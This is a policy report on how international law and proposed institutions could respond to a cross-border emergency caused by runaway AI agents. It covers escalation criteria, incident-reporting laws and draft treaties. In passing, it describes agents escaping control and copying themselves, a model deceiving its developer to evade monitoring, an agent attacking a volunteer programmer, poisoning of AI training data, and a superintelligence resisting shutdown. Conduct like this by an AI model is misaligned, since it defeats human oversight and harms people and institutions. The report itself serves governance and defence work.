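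Courts have also been strict. In 1989, Hungary stopped work on a dam it had agreed to build with Czechoslovakia, citing environmental dangers. The International Court of Justice rejected the plea in 1997 because the dangers were uncertain and mostly lay far in the future, and Hungary had other ways to deal with them. It added that the state making the plea is not the sole judge of whether it has met the conditions. The government would have a much stronger case if agents were shutting down hospitals, but it would still have to act first and learn years later whether it had been entitled to, and it might owe compensation either way.

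Governments sometimes clean up computers in other countries without asking, and face few consequences. In 2019, French police took over a server in France that controlled a virus called Retadup and used it to make the virus delete itself from about 850,000 computers, most of them in Latin America. No government seems to have objected publicly. The operation is a poor precedent for disabling a leading company's servers against its government's wishes, because it damaged nothing and helped everyone except the criminals.

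### Self-defence

Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Unlike the other rules, it permits military force. A state that uses force this way must report it to the Security Council immediately but does not need the Council's permission.

Most governments accept that a cyber operation can be an armed attack if its effects resemble those of bombs or missiles. Stealing data would not qualify. AI agents killing patients on a large scale might, but probably not if the deaths were accidental, since an attack is usually intentional.

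The company's private status is another obstacle. After 11 September 2001, the Council recognized the right of self-defence even though al-Qaeda was not a state, and the United States has since claimed a right to strike armed groups in countries that are "unwilling or unable" to stop them. Many governments reject that claim, and the International Court of Justice has shown little sympathy for it. Even supporters of the claim developed it for groups that intended to kill.

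Self-defence is especially dangerous when attribution is disputed. On 16 October 1987, during the war between Iran and Iraq, a missile hit the *Sea Isle City*, a tanker flying the American flag, near Kuwait. The United States blamed Iran and destroyed two Iranian oil platforms three days later, within the same 72 hours that the test case allows. In 2003, sixteen years after the attack, the International Court of Justice ruled that the evidence did not prove that Iran had fired the missile.

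### Variant 2

State A refuses to stop its company. On the first day, the other governments could send state A the evidence through every available channel, to establish that it knows. The five host governments could disconnect the rented servers under their own laws, and all the affected countries could block traffic from the company's networks. Neither step would require proof that state A had broken the law.

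That could greatly reduce the harm, provided every host acts. If one of the five also refuses, it may be breaking the same duty as state A, and the affected governments could consider countermeasures against it too. The agents still on the company's own computers would be the hardest to stop. Only a few governments could break into a leading AI company's network within three days, and they would have to attack the infrastructure of a nuclear-armed permanent member to do it.

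The lawful options are therefore better at protecting the victims than at acting on the source. Action by individual states does well on speed and blocking, because nobody has to vote and each government's orders bind the people on its territory. It fails on reach in Variant 2, because nobody outside state A has the authority to make the company withdraw its model.

### Variant 3

In Variant 3, state A and its rival each think the other is responsible. If the rival remotely disabled servers in state A to contain the agents, officials there would see a hostile government's hackers inside their data centres during a crisis. They could not easily tell whether the intruders were stopping the agents, stealing the model or preparing a larger attack. Commercial cloud companies also serve armed forces, so a poorly aimed shutdown might disable military systems. State A might then respond, claiming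 self-defence, and to the rival this would look like the attack it had feared.

The law does little to prevent this, because both governments could invoke it in good faith. Each would describe its own action as a countermeasure or a necessity and the other's as an attack. Entering the other side's machines would also damage the evidence, since neither would trust logs that the other could have altered.

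A safer plan is for both governments to act at the same time and only at home. State A would halt its company's agents, the rival would shut down any it found on its own territory, and both would send the list of foreign servers to the host governments. Nobody would have to admit anything. The two governments could use the incident channel to agree on a time and to explain any unusual activity beforehand, as Johnson did in 1967. Officials would have to work out the procedure in advance, when neither side was accusing the other, and decide who may start it without consulting a president.

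## Who would decide that an AI incident is an international emergency?

Somebody first has to tell governments that an emergency has begun, whether they then act through the Security Council, an AI agency or separately at home. The WHO's Director-General can do this for a disease, but no treaty gives anyone the same job for AI. The test case leaves out part of this problem because its 72 hours start only once a government has identified the company and the servers.

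### Why the alarm may come late

A runaway agent can at first look like an ordinary fault, such as a server crash, a few accounts behaving strangely, or an outage in a hospital's booking system. OpenAI's investigation in July 2026, for example, began with a broken server.

The evidence can also disappear quickly. According to *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a guide by the law firm act legal, the European Commission thinks early signs of a serious incident are often scattered and may be gone by the time a company notices the incident. The Commission therefore expects developers to keep records continuously.

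Those records belong to the developer, which has reasons to hope for a harmless explanation. In *The First 72 Hours After a Frontier-AI Incident*, a blog post presenting an early-stage proposal, Xiyue (2026) argues that the developer has the fastest access to the evidence but should not certify its own account of what happened. Some harmless explanations will be true. For example, the logs may be faulty, or an attack that worked in the laboratory may fail everywhere else.

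### Eight questions

Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, propose a way to decide which incidents need an international response. They collected 27 possible criteria from AI laws, incident databases and the rules of other industries, and kept eight. An assessor works through them in order:

1. Did an AI system help cause the incident? The assessor rates the confidence in the answer as high, medium or low. A doubtful case stays under review while investigators look for more evidence.
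2. Is the system in scope? Some laws leave out military systems, but this framework excludes nothing.
3. Does the incident call for immediate escalation? It does if a model has given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also does if somebody has stolen the weights of a dangerous model (the numbers that make it work) and nobody has confirmed that the theft is contained, or if the developer cannot confirm that it is able to correct or shut down its system.
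4. Is the incident part of a pattern? Incidents with a shared technical cause count together if they happen within about 30 days. The limit is 60 days for similar uses or victims, and 90 days for similar behaviour in different models.
5. Has it caused a recognized kind of harm, and does that harm reach one of the top two levels on a five-level scale?
6. Does containing the incident, or dealing with its spread across borders, require international coordination? Confirmed harm in two countries is enough.
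7. Has it caused irreversible harm with consequences for other countries?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a weakness in other developers' systems or in other countries?

There are three possible outcomes. "Escalate" calls for an international response, "alert" means sharing information or offering help, and "discard" means no international action is needed. A "yes" to question 3, 5, 6 or 7 normally leads to escalation, while a near miss leads to an alert.

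### The test on ten incidents

Gomez and colleagues tried the questions on ten real or alleged incidents. Five came out as "escalate", two as "alert" and three as "discard".

| Incident | What happened | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber-espionage | State-sponsored hackers used Anthropic's Claude Code against critical infrastructure in several countries | Escalate |
| Sexualized deepfakes | Users of the chatbot Grok made up to 6,700 images an hour without consent, some of them of children | Escalate |
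| Psychological harm | About 500,000 ChatGPT users a week showed risk factors such as psychosis or suicidal thoughts | Escalate |
| Influence campaign | Russian military intelligence paid for fake news made with AI | Escalate |
| Data poisoning | More than 280 websites planted Russian propaganda for AI models to learn from | Escalate |
| Exposed database | Researchers needed less than three minutes to reach 1.5 million access tokens on Moltbook, a platform for agents | Alert |
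| Attack on a programmer | An agent publicly attacked a volunteer who had rejected its code | Alert |
| Alleged ricin plot | Indian authorities stopped a suspected poison attack; nobody confirmed that AI was involved | Discard |
| Military targeting | Israel's armed forces reportedly used AI to choose targets in Gaza | Discard |
| School shooting in Canada | OpenAI had flagged the attacker's violent chats but did not tell the police | Discard |

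The questions worked best for sudden, severe incidents in which investigators could trace the AI system's role, and less well elsewhere. Gomez and colleagues give two different explanations for the Grok result, saying in one place that the combined harm was severe enough and in another that only its spread across borders led to escalation. More oddly, the assessors discarded the military case as out of scope, although it was probably the most severe of the ten and their own second question excludes no field. If governments adopted such an exclusion, a country could avoid an alarm by calling its agents military.

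Ten incidents are also too few to show how often the questions would give a wrong answer, and other assessors might have judged some incidents differently. The most recent incident was in February 2026, before OpenAI's agents attacked RubyGems, so the test provides little evidence about runaway agents.

### What a trigger needs

A trigger works only if somebody has first defined what counts as an incident and how to measure the harm, and if the person applying the trigger has the data to check whether an incident fits that definition. Gomez and colleagues argue that countries which write triggers before putting the definitions and data in place will end up with rules that look complete but do not work.

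Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, identify four design patterns that cause incidents to be missed. The most serious for a fast emergency is waiting for confirmed harm. A developer may know that thieves have copied its model but cannot see what they do with it, while a hospital sees the damage but not the model behind it. Gomez and Machado suggest working out in advance who can observe each stage of an incident and choosing the trigger accordingly.

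Another mistake is to judge each incident separately. The Medicare break-in and the start of the Hugging Face incident were 20 days apart, so they might have counted as a pattern under the 30-day limit. But only OpenAI had the data to connect them, and it had not yet noticed the first.

Legal wording can also be impossible to apply quickly. An engineer on a night shift can check whether a server is still sending traffic, but not whether there has been an "infringement of obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights". Gomez and colleagues want regulators to agree in advance on measurable criteria to use in place of such wording.

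The fourth pattern is to treat continuing harm as a single event. Chatbots affect some users' mental health every week in many countries, so an alarm for cross-border harm would sound constantly. Banks deal with a similar problem by reacting when fraud rises above its usual level. This problem matters a great deal for psychological harm but much less for agents breaking into hospitals.

### How much must anyone know about the cause?

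"Attribution" can mean finding out whether AI caused the harm, whose model it was and where it is running, or who is to blame. An emergency order depends on knowing where the agents are running, but blame can be determined later.

Gomez and colleagues considered including intent in their criteria but dropped it, because investigators can rarely establish intent in the first days and an international response does not depend on it. The health rules likewise apply to outbreaks of any origin.

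It may also be impossible to determine who is to blame. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, automated trading programs reacted to one another and briefly wiped almost a trillion dollars off the value of American shares, and experts still disagree about the cause. If AI agents from several companies cause an emergency by reacting to one another, there may be no single culprit, so a declaration should not depend on naming one.

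### Which legal triggers would have fired?

The laws in force require reports from companies. Under the EU's AI Act, a "serious incident" is one that directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

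The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI adds reporting deadlines of two to fifteen days for the companies that sign it. The deadlines start when a company learns that its model was involved or reasonably suspects that the model caused the harm.

California's SB 53 uses a different term, "critical safety incident". The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an online collection of AI laws, lists four kinds:

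1. Somebody gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
2. A "catastrophic risk" becomes real and causes harm. The law defines this as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have helped to make a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped control.
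3. The developer loses control of a model, and somebody dies or is injured.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion therefore don't apply to every report. One injury is enough if the developer has lost control of the model. The law has a second definition, for whistleblowers, in Public.law's *Labor Code section 1107*. Unlike the company's own reporting duty, this definition counts property damage from the theft of a model's weights.

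The table assumes that in Variant 1 the company learns of its role when the 72 hours start, that it has signed the EU code and that both laws cover its model. The last row covers the makers of the software that the agents break into and uses the deadlines in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, as listed by the law firm Taylor Wessing.

| Trigger | Deadline | Result in Variant 1 |
|---|---|---|
| EU code: critical infrastructure | 2 days | In time, but only if the disruption is serious and irreversible |
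| EU code: serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | Applies, but the report may arrive two days too late |
| EU code: death | 10 days | Too late |
| EU code: other serious harm | 15 days | Too late |
| SB 53: critical safety incident | 15 days | Too late |
| SB 53: the same, with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | In time, but probably only after a patient has been hurt |
| Cyber Resilience Act: attackers are exploiting a flaw in a product | 24 hours, with details within 72 | In time, but the warning concerns the flaw, not the agents |

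The EU's five-day rule is the most likely to apply, but it is too slow. OpenAI linked its agents to Hugging Face on 20 July, so a report under that rule could have arrived as late as 25 July, twelve days after the agents lost access. California's 24-hour rule is fast, but it applies only if the incident meets one of the four definitions. The company would have to either learn that somebody had been hurt in a hospital it has no contact with or show that its agents had deceived it. SB 53 also covers only models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, so it leaves out smaller models that may be just as good at hacking.

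Asking the eight questions would have given an answer immediately, but no government is obliged to ask them. Variant 1 calls for escalation at question 3 if the company cannot confirm that it can stop all its agents. Otherwise, it calls for escalation by question 6, because hospitals in several countries have been harmed.

Even a report that arrives on time may stay with the authority that receives it. Under the EU code, reports go to the AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities. In California, urgent reports go to a suitable authority, such as the police, and ordinary ones go to the state's Office of Emergency Services. California may pass a report to the federal government, but must first weigh the risk to trade secrets and national security. SB 53 does not require anyone to tell the five host countries.

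### From a report to an emergency

A duty to report an incident does not determine when an emergency response should start. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a 2025 study by Somani, Friedman and colleagues published by the research organization RAND, found no clear threshold for starting an emergency response when people lose control of an AI system. Governments and companies also lacked a shared framework for analysing the danger and disagreed about the best warning signs. Detection relied on tests before release and on developers' own monitoring, with few independent checks. The study recommends a common definition, mandatory reporting and regular exercises. It also warns that containment may fail if a system gains control of enough resources before anyone notices.

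The Athens Roundtable, an annual meeting on AI and law, discussed the same gap in London in December 2025. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* summarizes a closed session of 36 experts from 12 countries. They noted that most incidents come to light through journalists, social media and lawsuits. Their recommendations included emergency powers with explicit activation thresholds and named leaders, mandatory reporting of severe incidents, and voluntary reporting of near misses. These ideas had notable support but not consensus, and the summary doesn't specify the thresholds.

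### False alarms and late alarms

A low threshold produces false alarms, and a high one produces late alarms. Let *p* be the chance that an emergency is real, *F* the cost of acting on a false alarm and *L* the extra harm from waiting if the alarm is real. Acting is better than waiting when

*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *F*, which is the same as *p* > *F* / (*F* + *L*).

If waiting during a real emergency would do nine times as much harm as a needless order, officials should act once the chance of a real emergency is above 10 per cent. Nobody could know these numbers exactly on the first day, but the five emergency orders should still have different thresholds because some would do more harm than others if they proved needless. An order to preserve logs would do little harm, so a suspicion should be enough to justify it. Withdrawing a model that millions of people use should require much better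 evidence.

Companies should not set the threshold for declaring an emergency alone. The company bears most of the losses from a false alarm, but people in other countries suffer most of the harm from a late one, so a company that considers only its own losses will wait too long.

Harm that cannot be undone is a reason to act earlier. Gomez and colleagues score how irreversible harm is, from 0 (fully reversible) to 1 (permanent), at four levels: stopping the process that does the harm, regaining control of the system, repairing the technology and restoring society to its earlier state. During the first assessment they use the worst score that fits the evidence, then lower it later if the facts allow. This seems sensible for agents that may be copying themselves. But an emergency order can also do permanent harm, for example if it cuts off a service that keeps patients alive.

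Frequent false alarms also lead people to ignore later warnings. After the 2009 swine flu pandemic was milder than many had feared, critics accused the WHO of exaggerating the danger, and five years later others accused it of acting too slowly on Ebola. Whoever declares AI emergencies would probably face both criticisms.

### Who could declare one?

The company could raise the alarm fastest, since it can read its own logs. The Canadian case in the table shows the risk of relying on the company. OpenAI closed the user's account but did not call the police, because the chats did not meet its internal threshold for a credible and imminent danger. A company should have a duty to raise the alarm, but others need to be able to raise it too.

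State A has direct authority over the company and can demand the logs if its own laws allow, which makes it the natural choice in Variant 1. In Variant 2 it would not declare an emergency, and in Variant 3 its rival would not believe it. An affected government can see the damage but has to guess at the cause.

Technical experts could help settle such disagreements. Several countries have AI safety institutes that test advanced models, but The Future Society points out that these institutes depend on companies' voluntary cooperation and cannot enforce anything, while the regulators with enforcement powers often lack the expertise. Xiyue would have independent experts diagnose the problem and accountable officials decide what to do, since science cannot determine what trade-offs a society should accept. If the incident might involve another country, the two sides would use a technical channel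 before publicly blaming anyone. The timetable is the weak point because officials would not decide until the second 24 hours. If the test case followed it, the five host countries would have as little as one day to carry out the orders.

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025, but the panel has no power to declare an emergency, investigate an incident or demand a company's logs. Its mandate covers only non-military AI. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity and summarize existing research in an annual report, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The co-chairs can also brief the Assembly up to twice a year. The United States voted against appointing the panel's members in February 2026, so it would probably resist giving the panel more powers.

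Before an emergency, the panel could still help governments agree on how to define one by assessing the evidence on which warning signs are reliable. Asking it to judge a live incident would be risky, even with a new mandate. Its 40 scientists, who are in different countries, would need secure access to the same evidence within hours, and a wrong judgment could damage trust in their annual reports.

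An international official with powers like those of the WHO's Director-General could decide faster than a panel. The official would need technical staff on duty at all hours and a right to see the company's logs. Without that right, any declaration would depend on what state A and the company chose to share.

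## What standing AI incident bodies have been proposed, and who could block them?

An official with the power to declare an AI emergency would need an organization to work for, and none exists. Proposals range from a data-sharing network of existing institutes to a treaty under which governments could bomb a data centre. Most of the proposed bodies could warn governments but not give them orders. The most detailed plan for a body that could give orders would let either the United States or China block them on its own.

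### Networks and convening powers

The lightest proposal builds on institutes that governments already have. Just Security's *Grok Showed the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like* calls for a standing Rapid Response Network of the AI safety institutes in Britain, Canada, the EU, India, Japan, Singapore and the United States, with China added. Members would have to share incident data within 24 to 48 hours whenever harm from an AI system crossed a border. Governments would also sign agreements to notify each other, and each would have to make a minimum response under its own laws.

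The argument rests on the sexualized deepfakes that the chatbot Grok began producing in large numbers in December 2025. Indonesia and Malaysia banned Grok, Britain's communications regulator opened an investigation, French authorities raided the Paris offices of the social network X, and California's attorney general sent a legal demand. Grok's developer, xAI, then blocked the images only in places where they were illegal. But these governments had enough information, since anyone could see the images. They lacked power over xAI outside their own borders, so a minimum response in every country would have helped more than faster data. Faster data would help more in a case like RubyGems, where the victims waited four months to learn whose agents had attacked them.

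In the test case, a network that used its full 48 hours would leave one day for everything else. The institutes would also need new powers, because most test models only with the companies' consent. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the London think tank Chatham House, proposes that governments give the institutes a formal role in crises and the money to carry it out, starting with rapid-response teams from allied countries that already trust one another with intelligence. Such teams could probably start sooner than a network that includes China, but they would be of little use if the agents came from a Chinese company.

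Jon Truby, a legal scholar at the National University of Singapore (NUS), addresses a more extreme case, in which a superintelligent system escapes human control and resists shutdown. The NUS Centre for International Law's *Dr Jon Truby's TIME Op-Ed Argues for a Global Legal and Diplomatic Plan* summarizes his proposal as a UN-backed framework with warning signs, crisis triggers, shutdown measures and a single authorized channel for communication and containment. A single channel would be useful even in a milder emergency, because a server owner who receives contradictory instructions from three governments may do nothing. The summary does not specify who would run the channel, and that choice would largely determine who could block it.

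In 2021, UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed a similar arrangement for crises of every kind, called the "Emergency Platform". The United Nations' *Strengthening the International Response to Complex Global Shocks* (2023) filled in the details. The platform would be a set of protocols, not a permanent body. The General Assembly would give the Secretary-General standing authority to activate it after consulting the Assembly's president, the governments concerned and, where appropriate, the president of the Security Council. None of them would have a veto. The Secretary-General would then bring together governments, UN agencies, companies and experts, with staff borrowed from a list drawn up in advance. Guterres's examples of possible shocks included large-scale destructive activity in cyberspace.

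Even this version gave nobody the power to issue orders. Participants would make commitments and be accountable for keeping them, and the platform would fully respect each state's sovereignty. The closest precedent was a group on food, energy and finance that Guterres convened in April 2022, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine had pushed up prices. It started work weeks after the invasion, which was reasonable for a food crisis but would be far too slow for an emergency involving AI agents.

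Governments then removed most of the plan. During the 2024 negotiations on the Pact for the Future, a broad declaration on UN reform, the United States said it appreciated the call for emergency protocols, according to a statement quoted by Global Policy Forum (2024). The third draft still asked the Secretary-General to propose such protocols, with criteria for starting and ending a platform. Häring, a critic, reports in *Emergency powers for the UN Secretary-General are quietly dropped from the Pact* that the negotiators circulated a rewritten passage on 13 September, nine days before the Assembly adopted the Pact.

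The final text, the United Nations' *The Pact for the Future* (2024), does not mention the platform in its passage on global shocks. It asks the Secretary-General only to "consider approaches" to a stronger UN response "within existing authorities". The Pact is also non-binding, as Farand (2024) notes in *Link between climate and peace cut from UN Pact for the Future*. Guterres nevertheless presented it as a commitment "to mount an immediate and coordinated response to complex shocks", according to Africanews' *UN General Assembly approves blueprint to foster global unity* (2024). The United Nations' follow-up page, *Action 54(a)*, lists an internal task team, a short paper and consultations with governments planned for the end of 2025.

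A Secretary-General can still call a meeting about runaway agents, as Guterres did about food prices, but the Pact adds no new authority for this. Its definition of a complex global shock would also fit poorly, because the event must severely disrupt "a significant proportion of countries and the global population". An attack on hospitals in a dozen countries might not qualify until the 72 hours were over.

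### An agency for AI

In *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action* (2026), Simon Chesterman, a law professor in Singapore, and Wendy Hall, a British computer scientist, propose an International Artificial Intelligence Agency. Both served on the UN's advisory body on AI. The agency would collect evidence, support common standards for testing models and reporting incidents, help governments that lack expertise, and give them a trusted place to share information about dangerous models. It would not be a world government for AI or license every model, and nothing in the plan would let it order a company to stop.

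Under Chesterman and Hall's proposal, a coalition of willing governments could start the agency without waiting for every country to agree. Members might include Britain, France, Germany, India, Japan, Singapore and the Gulf states. Chesterman and Hall consider the United States and China indispensable in the long run but would not let them "hold the entire process hostage at the outset". Starting without these two countries avoids the vetoes most likely to be used, but it also leaves out the two governments that could give orders to most of the leading AI companies.

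In February 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI told a summit in New Delhi that the world "urgently" needed something like the IAEA for AI, Just Security reported. On 2 July he supported a different idea in the *Financial Times*, a "simple framework" built around an American-led forum of governments, independent experts and others. Chesterman and Hall welcomed the forum as better than leaving every country to improvise, but objected that Altman had not mentioned the UN. An American-led forum might reach American companies quickly, but it would be much less useful if the American government refused to act, and China would be unlikely to take instructions from such a forum.

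The IAEA can do less in an emergency than the comparison with it suggests. Its inspectors check that countries do not divert nuclear material into weapons. If they find a violation, the agency's board reports it to the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto action. The board reported Iran in February 2006, and the Council imposed its first sanctions that December. The permanent members are also the five countries that the nuclear non-proliferation treaty allows to have nuclear weapons, and they accept IAEA inspections only at sites they volunteer. An exact copy for AI would therefore be weakest in the countries most likely to be state A.

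Just Security argues against waiting for an AI version of the IAEA because, it says, the original took a decade to ratify. That seems too pessimistic, since President Dwight Eisenhower proposed the IAEA in December 1953 and its statute took effect in July 1957. But even three and a half years is a long time in AI, so it is sensible to build a notification network first.

### A treaty with the power to stop AI projects

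The most detailed plan comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit whose researchers think that superintelligent AI would probably cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a complete draft treaty with commentary. The treaty mainly aims to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, which it defines as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. Countries would ban any training run that uses more than 10<sup>24</sup> computing operations. Anyone whose AI chips are together more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in monitored facilities.

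Two bodies would run the treaty. The Executive Council would start with only the United States and China and could admit others later. It would decide by consensus. Below it, a Coalition Technical Body under a Director-General would track chips, watch large training runs and propose changes to the limits. Each Council member could veto the technical body's decisions.

Several of the powers come with short deadlines or take effect at once:

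| Power | Time limit | Who could block it |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect a suspected site | Access within 24 hours of the Council's decision | The United States or China |
| Demand an explanation from another country | Acknowledgement in 36 hours, explanation in 5 days | Nobody, though the country might not answer |
| Change technical limits urgently | Immediate effect for 30 days | The United States or China, perhaps even within the 30 days |
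| Pause a training run | None | The United States or China |
| Take "protective action" | None | Nobody beforehand |

The draft is unclear about whether a Council member could veto urgent changes during their first 30 days. The Director-General could make such changes at once if inaction posed a security risk, and they would need the Council's approval only after 30 days. But another clause gives each Council member a veto over the technical body's decisions, with no exception for that period. If state A were the United States or China, its lawyers would cite that clause.

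Another weak point of the inspections is that both the country under inspection and the country that requested it must approve the inspectors. The technical body would keep lists of approved inspectors, which should prevent a long argument when an inspection is requested, if governments had already agreed on the names.

"Protective actions" are the treaty's last resort. Given credible evidence that somebody was building superintelligence in breach of the rules, any party could sabotage the project's computers, seize its chips or destroy its hardware by military force. The action would have to be necessary and proportionate, and the acting government would publish its reasons, its targets and its conditions for stopping. The other parties would promise not to treat a justified action as aggression or retaliate for it.

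The Executive Council would review each action afterwards. Because the Council decides by consensus and the draft does not require anyone to abstain, the United States or China could apparently block a finding that its own attack had been unjustified. The treaty could not take away the rights of countries that had not joined. Scher and colleagues rely on self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter, including pre-emptive self-defence, which many governments reject even for ordinary weapons.

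The draft would fit the test case badly. A pause order covers training a model, but the agents attacking hospitals use a model that has already been trained. Protective actions cover the development or deployment of superintelligence, and agents can do a great deal of damage without being able to destroy humanity. The chip register would help officials find the machines that run the model, but not necessarily the ordinary rented servers the agents work from. Negotiators could add a chapter on incidents fairly easily, but they would find it harder to change the voting rule because it is there to persuade Washington and Beijing to sign.

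### Rules that keep one state from blocking

Governments have sometimes given up their vetoes in other treaties, at least on paper. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 lets any member demand a "challenge inspection" anywhere in another member's territory. The convention's 41-member executive council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members, or 31, vote within 12 hours that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in the vote, so an accused government has to persuade 31 others to block the inspection.

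Scher and colleagues cite the Chemical Weapons Convention's inspection procedure as the model for their own. Its most important feature is that an inspection goes ahead unless a large majority stops it, but their draft requires every Council member to approve an inspection.

Inspections under the convention are also slower than the 12-hour limit suggests. Inspectors must give at least 12 hours' notice before they arrive in the country, and the government can then take up to 108 hours to let them inside the site, which adds up to five days. Officials can use some of that time to cover equipment and protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons, though the inspectors can watch the exits from early on.

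No country has requested a challenge inspection since the convention took effect in 1997. An accuser that finds nothing loses credibility, and the accused may respond with a request of its own. Governments have preferred to ask questions instead. In October 2021, 45 of them put formal questions to Russia about the poisoning of opposition leader Alexei Navalny, and Russia replied with questions for them. The unused procedure may still deter some cheating, but nobody can measure how much. An AI body that depended on one government formally accusing another might sit idle in the same way, so its own staff should be able to start the process.

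The World Trade Organization (WTO) uses an even stronger rule, known as reverse consensus. Before 1995, a government that lost a trade dispute could block the ruling because every member had to accept it. Now a ruling stands unless every member rejects it, including the winner, which has never happened.

The United States stopped the system another way, by refusing from 2017 to approve new judges for the WTO's appeals body, whose appointments still require ordinary consensus. In December 2019 the body had too few judges left to hear new cases. A government that loses a case can now keep the ruling from taking effect by filing an appeal that the body cannot hear, as India, Indonesia and the United States itself have done. The UN's sanctions on Iran ran into similar trouble when the committee overseeing them had no chair or experts. An AI body would therefore need to protect its appointments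 and budget from vetoes as carefully as its emergency orders.

A third method lets an official act first and answer to governments later. The WHO's Director-General declares emergencies on this basis, but the International Seabed Authority comes closer to what an AI body would need. It supervises companies that explore the deep seabed for minerals, and its council can order them to suspend work that threatens serious harm to the sea. Until the council meets, the Authority's Secretary-General can impose temporary measures for up to 90 days. Commercial mining has not begun under the Authority's rules, so this power is largely untested. The United States never joined the treaty that created the Authority, and in April 2025 President Donald Trump told officials to speed up American permits for mining in international waters.

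Governments can also consent in advance. In 2004 Liberia, where many of the world's merchant ships are registered, agreed to let the US Navy board Liberian ships suspected of carrying materials for weapons of mass destruction. The Americans must ask first, but if Liberia does not answer within two hours, they may treat its silence as consent. The United States has similar agreements with other countries, including Belize. In May 2011 an American destroyer stopped a Belize-registered ship suspected of taking missile parts from North Korea to Myanmar. Belize gave permission, but the North Korean crew refused to let anyone aboard. The destroyer did not use force, and the ship eventually turned back.

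This is probably the most useful precedent for the five host countries. Each could agree now that when it receives a properly documented list, a named official will disconnect the servers unless a minister objects within two hours. The country would keep control, but failure to reach a minister would no longer delay the response.

Advance consent is much weaker when a government changes its mind. In the African Union's founding treaty, members agreed that the Union could intervene in cases such as genocide and crimes against humanity. In December 2015, during a violent political crisis in Burundi, the Union authorized 5,000 troops and gave the government 96 hours to accept them. Burundi's president threatened to fight them. The following month, African leaders decided not to send the force without his agreement.

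### Drafting the treaty before the crisis

Negotiating any of these rules would normally take years. Wilkinson and colleagues therefore argue that governments should write treaties now and keep them ready, because a disaster may briefly make politically impossible agreements possible. The main obligations and definitions would be fixed in advance. The rest would come in modules, so governments could pick the parts that suited the crisis, and existing agencies would enforce the treaties where possible.

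Their example is an agreement to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, climate-warming gases used in refrigerators and air conditioners. An American-led draft was ready years before governments adopted the agreement in Kigali in 2016. The example supports having a draft ready but offers little evidence about speed, because governments were not responding to an emergency when they adopted the Kigali amendment, and it did not take effect until 2019.

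Countries can agree to apply a treaty provisionally before it formally takes effect. Syria did this when it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, a month before the convention took effect there. An AI treaty could include a similar clause, though some governments would need their parliaments' permission to use it.

Wilkinson and colleagues draw on three past crises and consider the response to the 2007–08 financial crash the most successful. All the large economies were losing banks at once, experts understood how the losses spread, and central banks already had emergency powers. On 8 October 2008, six central banks, including those of the United States, Britain and the eurozone, cut interest rates together. Each used its own legal authority, much as aviation regulators did when they grounded the Boeing 737 MAX. Permanent reforms followed, including a new Financial Stability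 Board and stricter rules on how much capital banks must hold. Poorer countries also suffered from the crash but had little say in those rules.

The WannaCry attack of May 2017 is closer to the test case. Malicious software encrypted files on more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and disrupted over a third of the regional trusts in England's health service. By that evening an independent researcher had stopped the spread by registering a web address that the software was checking. It was lucky that the software could be stopped so simply. Private companies and the new National Cyber Security Centre led Britain's initial response. Britain centralized its response to cyberattacks afterwards, but the attack led to very little new international governance, which the paper attributes to the fact that no institution had jurisdiction over the attack.

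COVID-19 is their example of failed cooperation. Governments quarrelled over the origin of the virus, distrusted the experts and competed for vaccines. The pandemic was far deadlier than WannaCry and did far more economic damage than most financial crises, so the size of a disaster does not determine whether countries cooperate.

From these cases, Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that lasting agreement is most likely when the damage is undeniable and hits all the major powers about equally, when people trust the relevant experts, and when a coordination mechanism already exists. Three crises are too few to establish a general rule, and the paper mostly covers reforms made after a crisis rather than orders issued during one. But the conditions seem plausible, and they make agreement look less likely in the harder variants. In Variant 2, state A's own hospitals may be working normally. In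 Variant 3, the argument over who released the agents would closely resemble the one over the origin of COVID-19.

### Objections

The most obvious objection is that the great powers would not join. The United States already rejects global governance of AI, and Wilkinson and colleagues point out that it can regulate AI companies at home. They add that China cannot accept checks that give outsiders access to confidential model weights.

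Scher and colleagues expect leaders to sign a treaty once they understand the danger, and they offer Washington and Beijing control over it, which leaves the veto problem in place. Chesterman and Hall would begin without the two powers and so give up direct influence over most of the leading companies. Preparing a draft and waiting for a crisis might bring in both countries, but probably too late to help with the emergency that changed their minds.

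The International Criminal Court shows that a body without the great powers can act against their leaders but depends on its members to enforce its decisions. China, Russia and the United States are not members and have no veto over its judges. In March 2023 the court issued an arrest warrant for Russian President Vladimir Putin over the deportation of Ukrainian children. Putin has since avoided some countries that would have to arrest him. But in September 2024 he visited Mongolia, a member that depends on Russia for fuel, and was not arrested. A small country that hosts servers for a powerful neighbour's AI company might likewise decline to enforce an AI incident body's decisions against that company.

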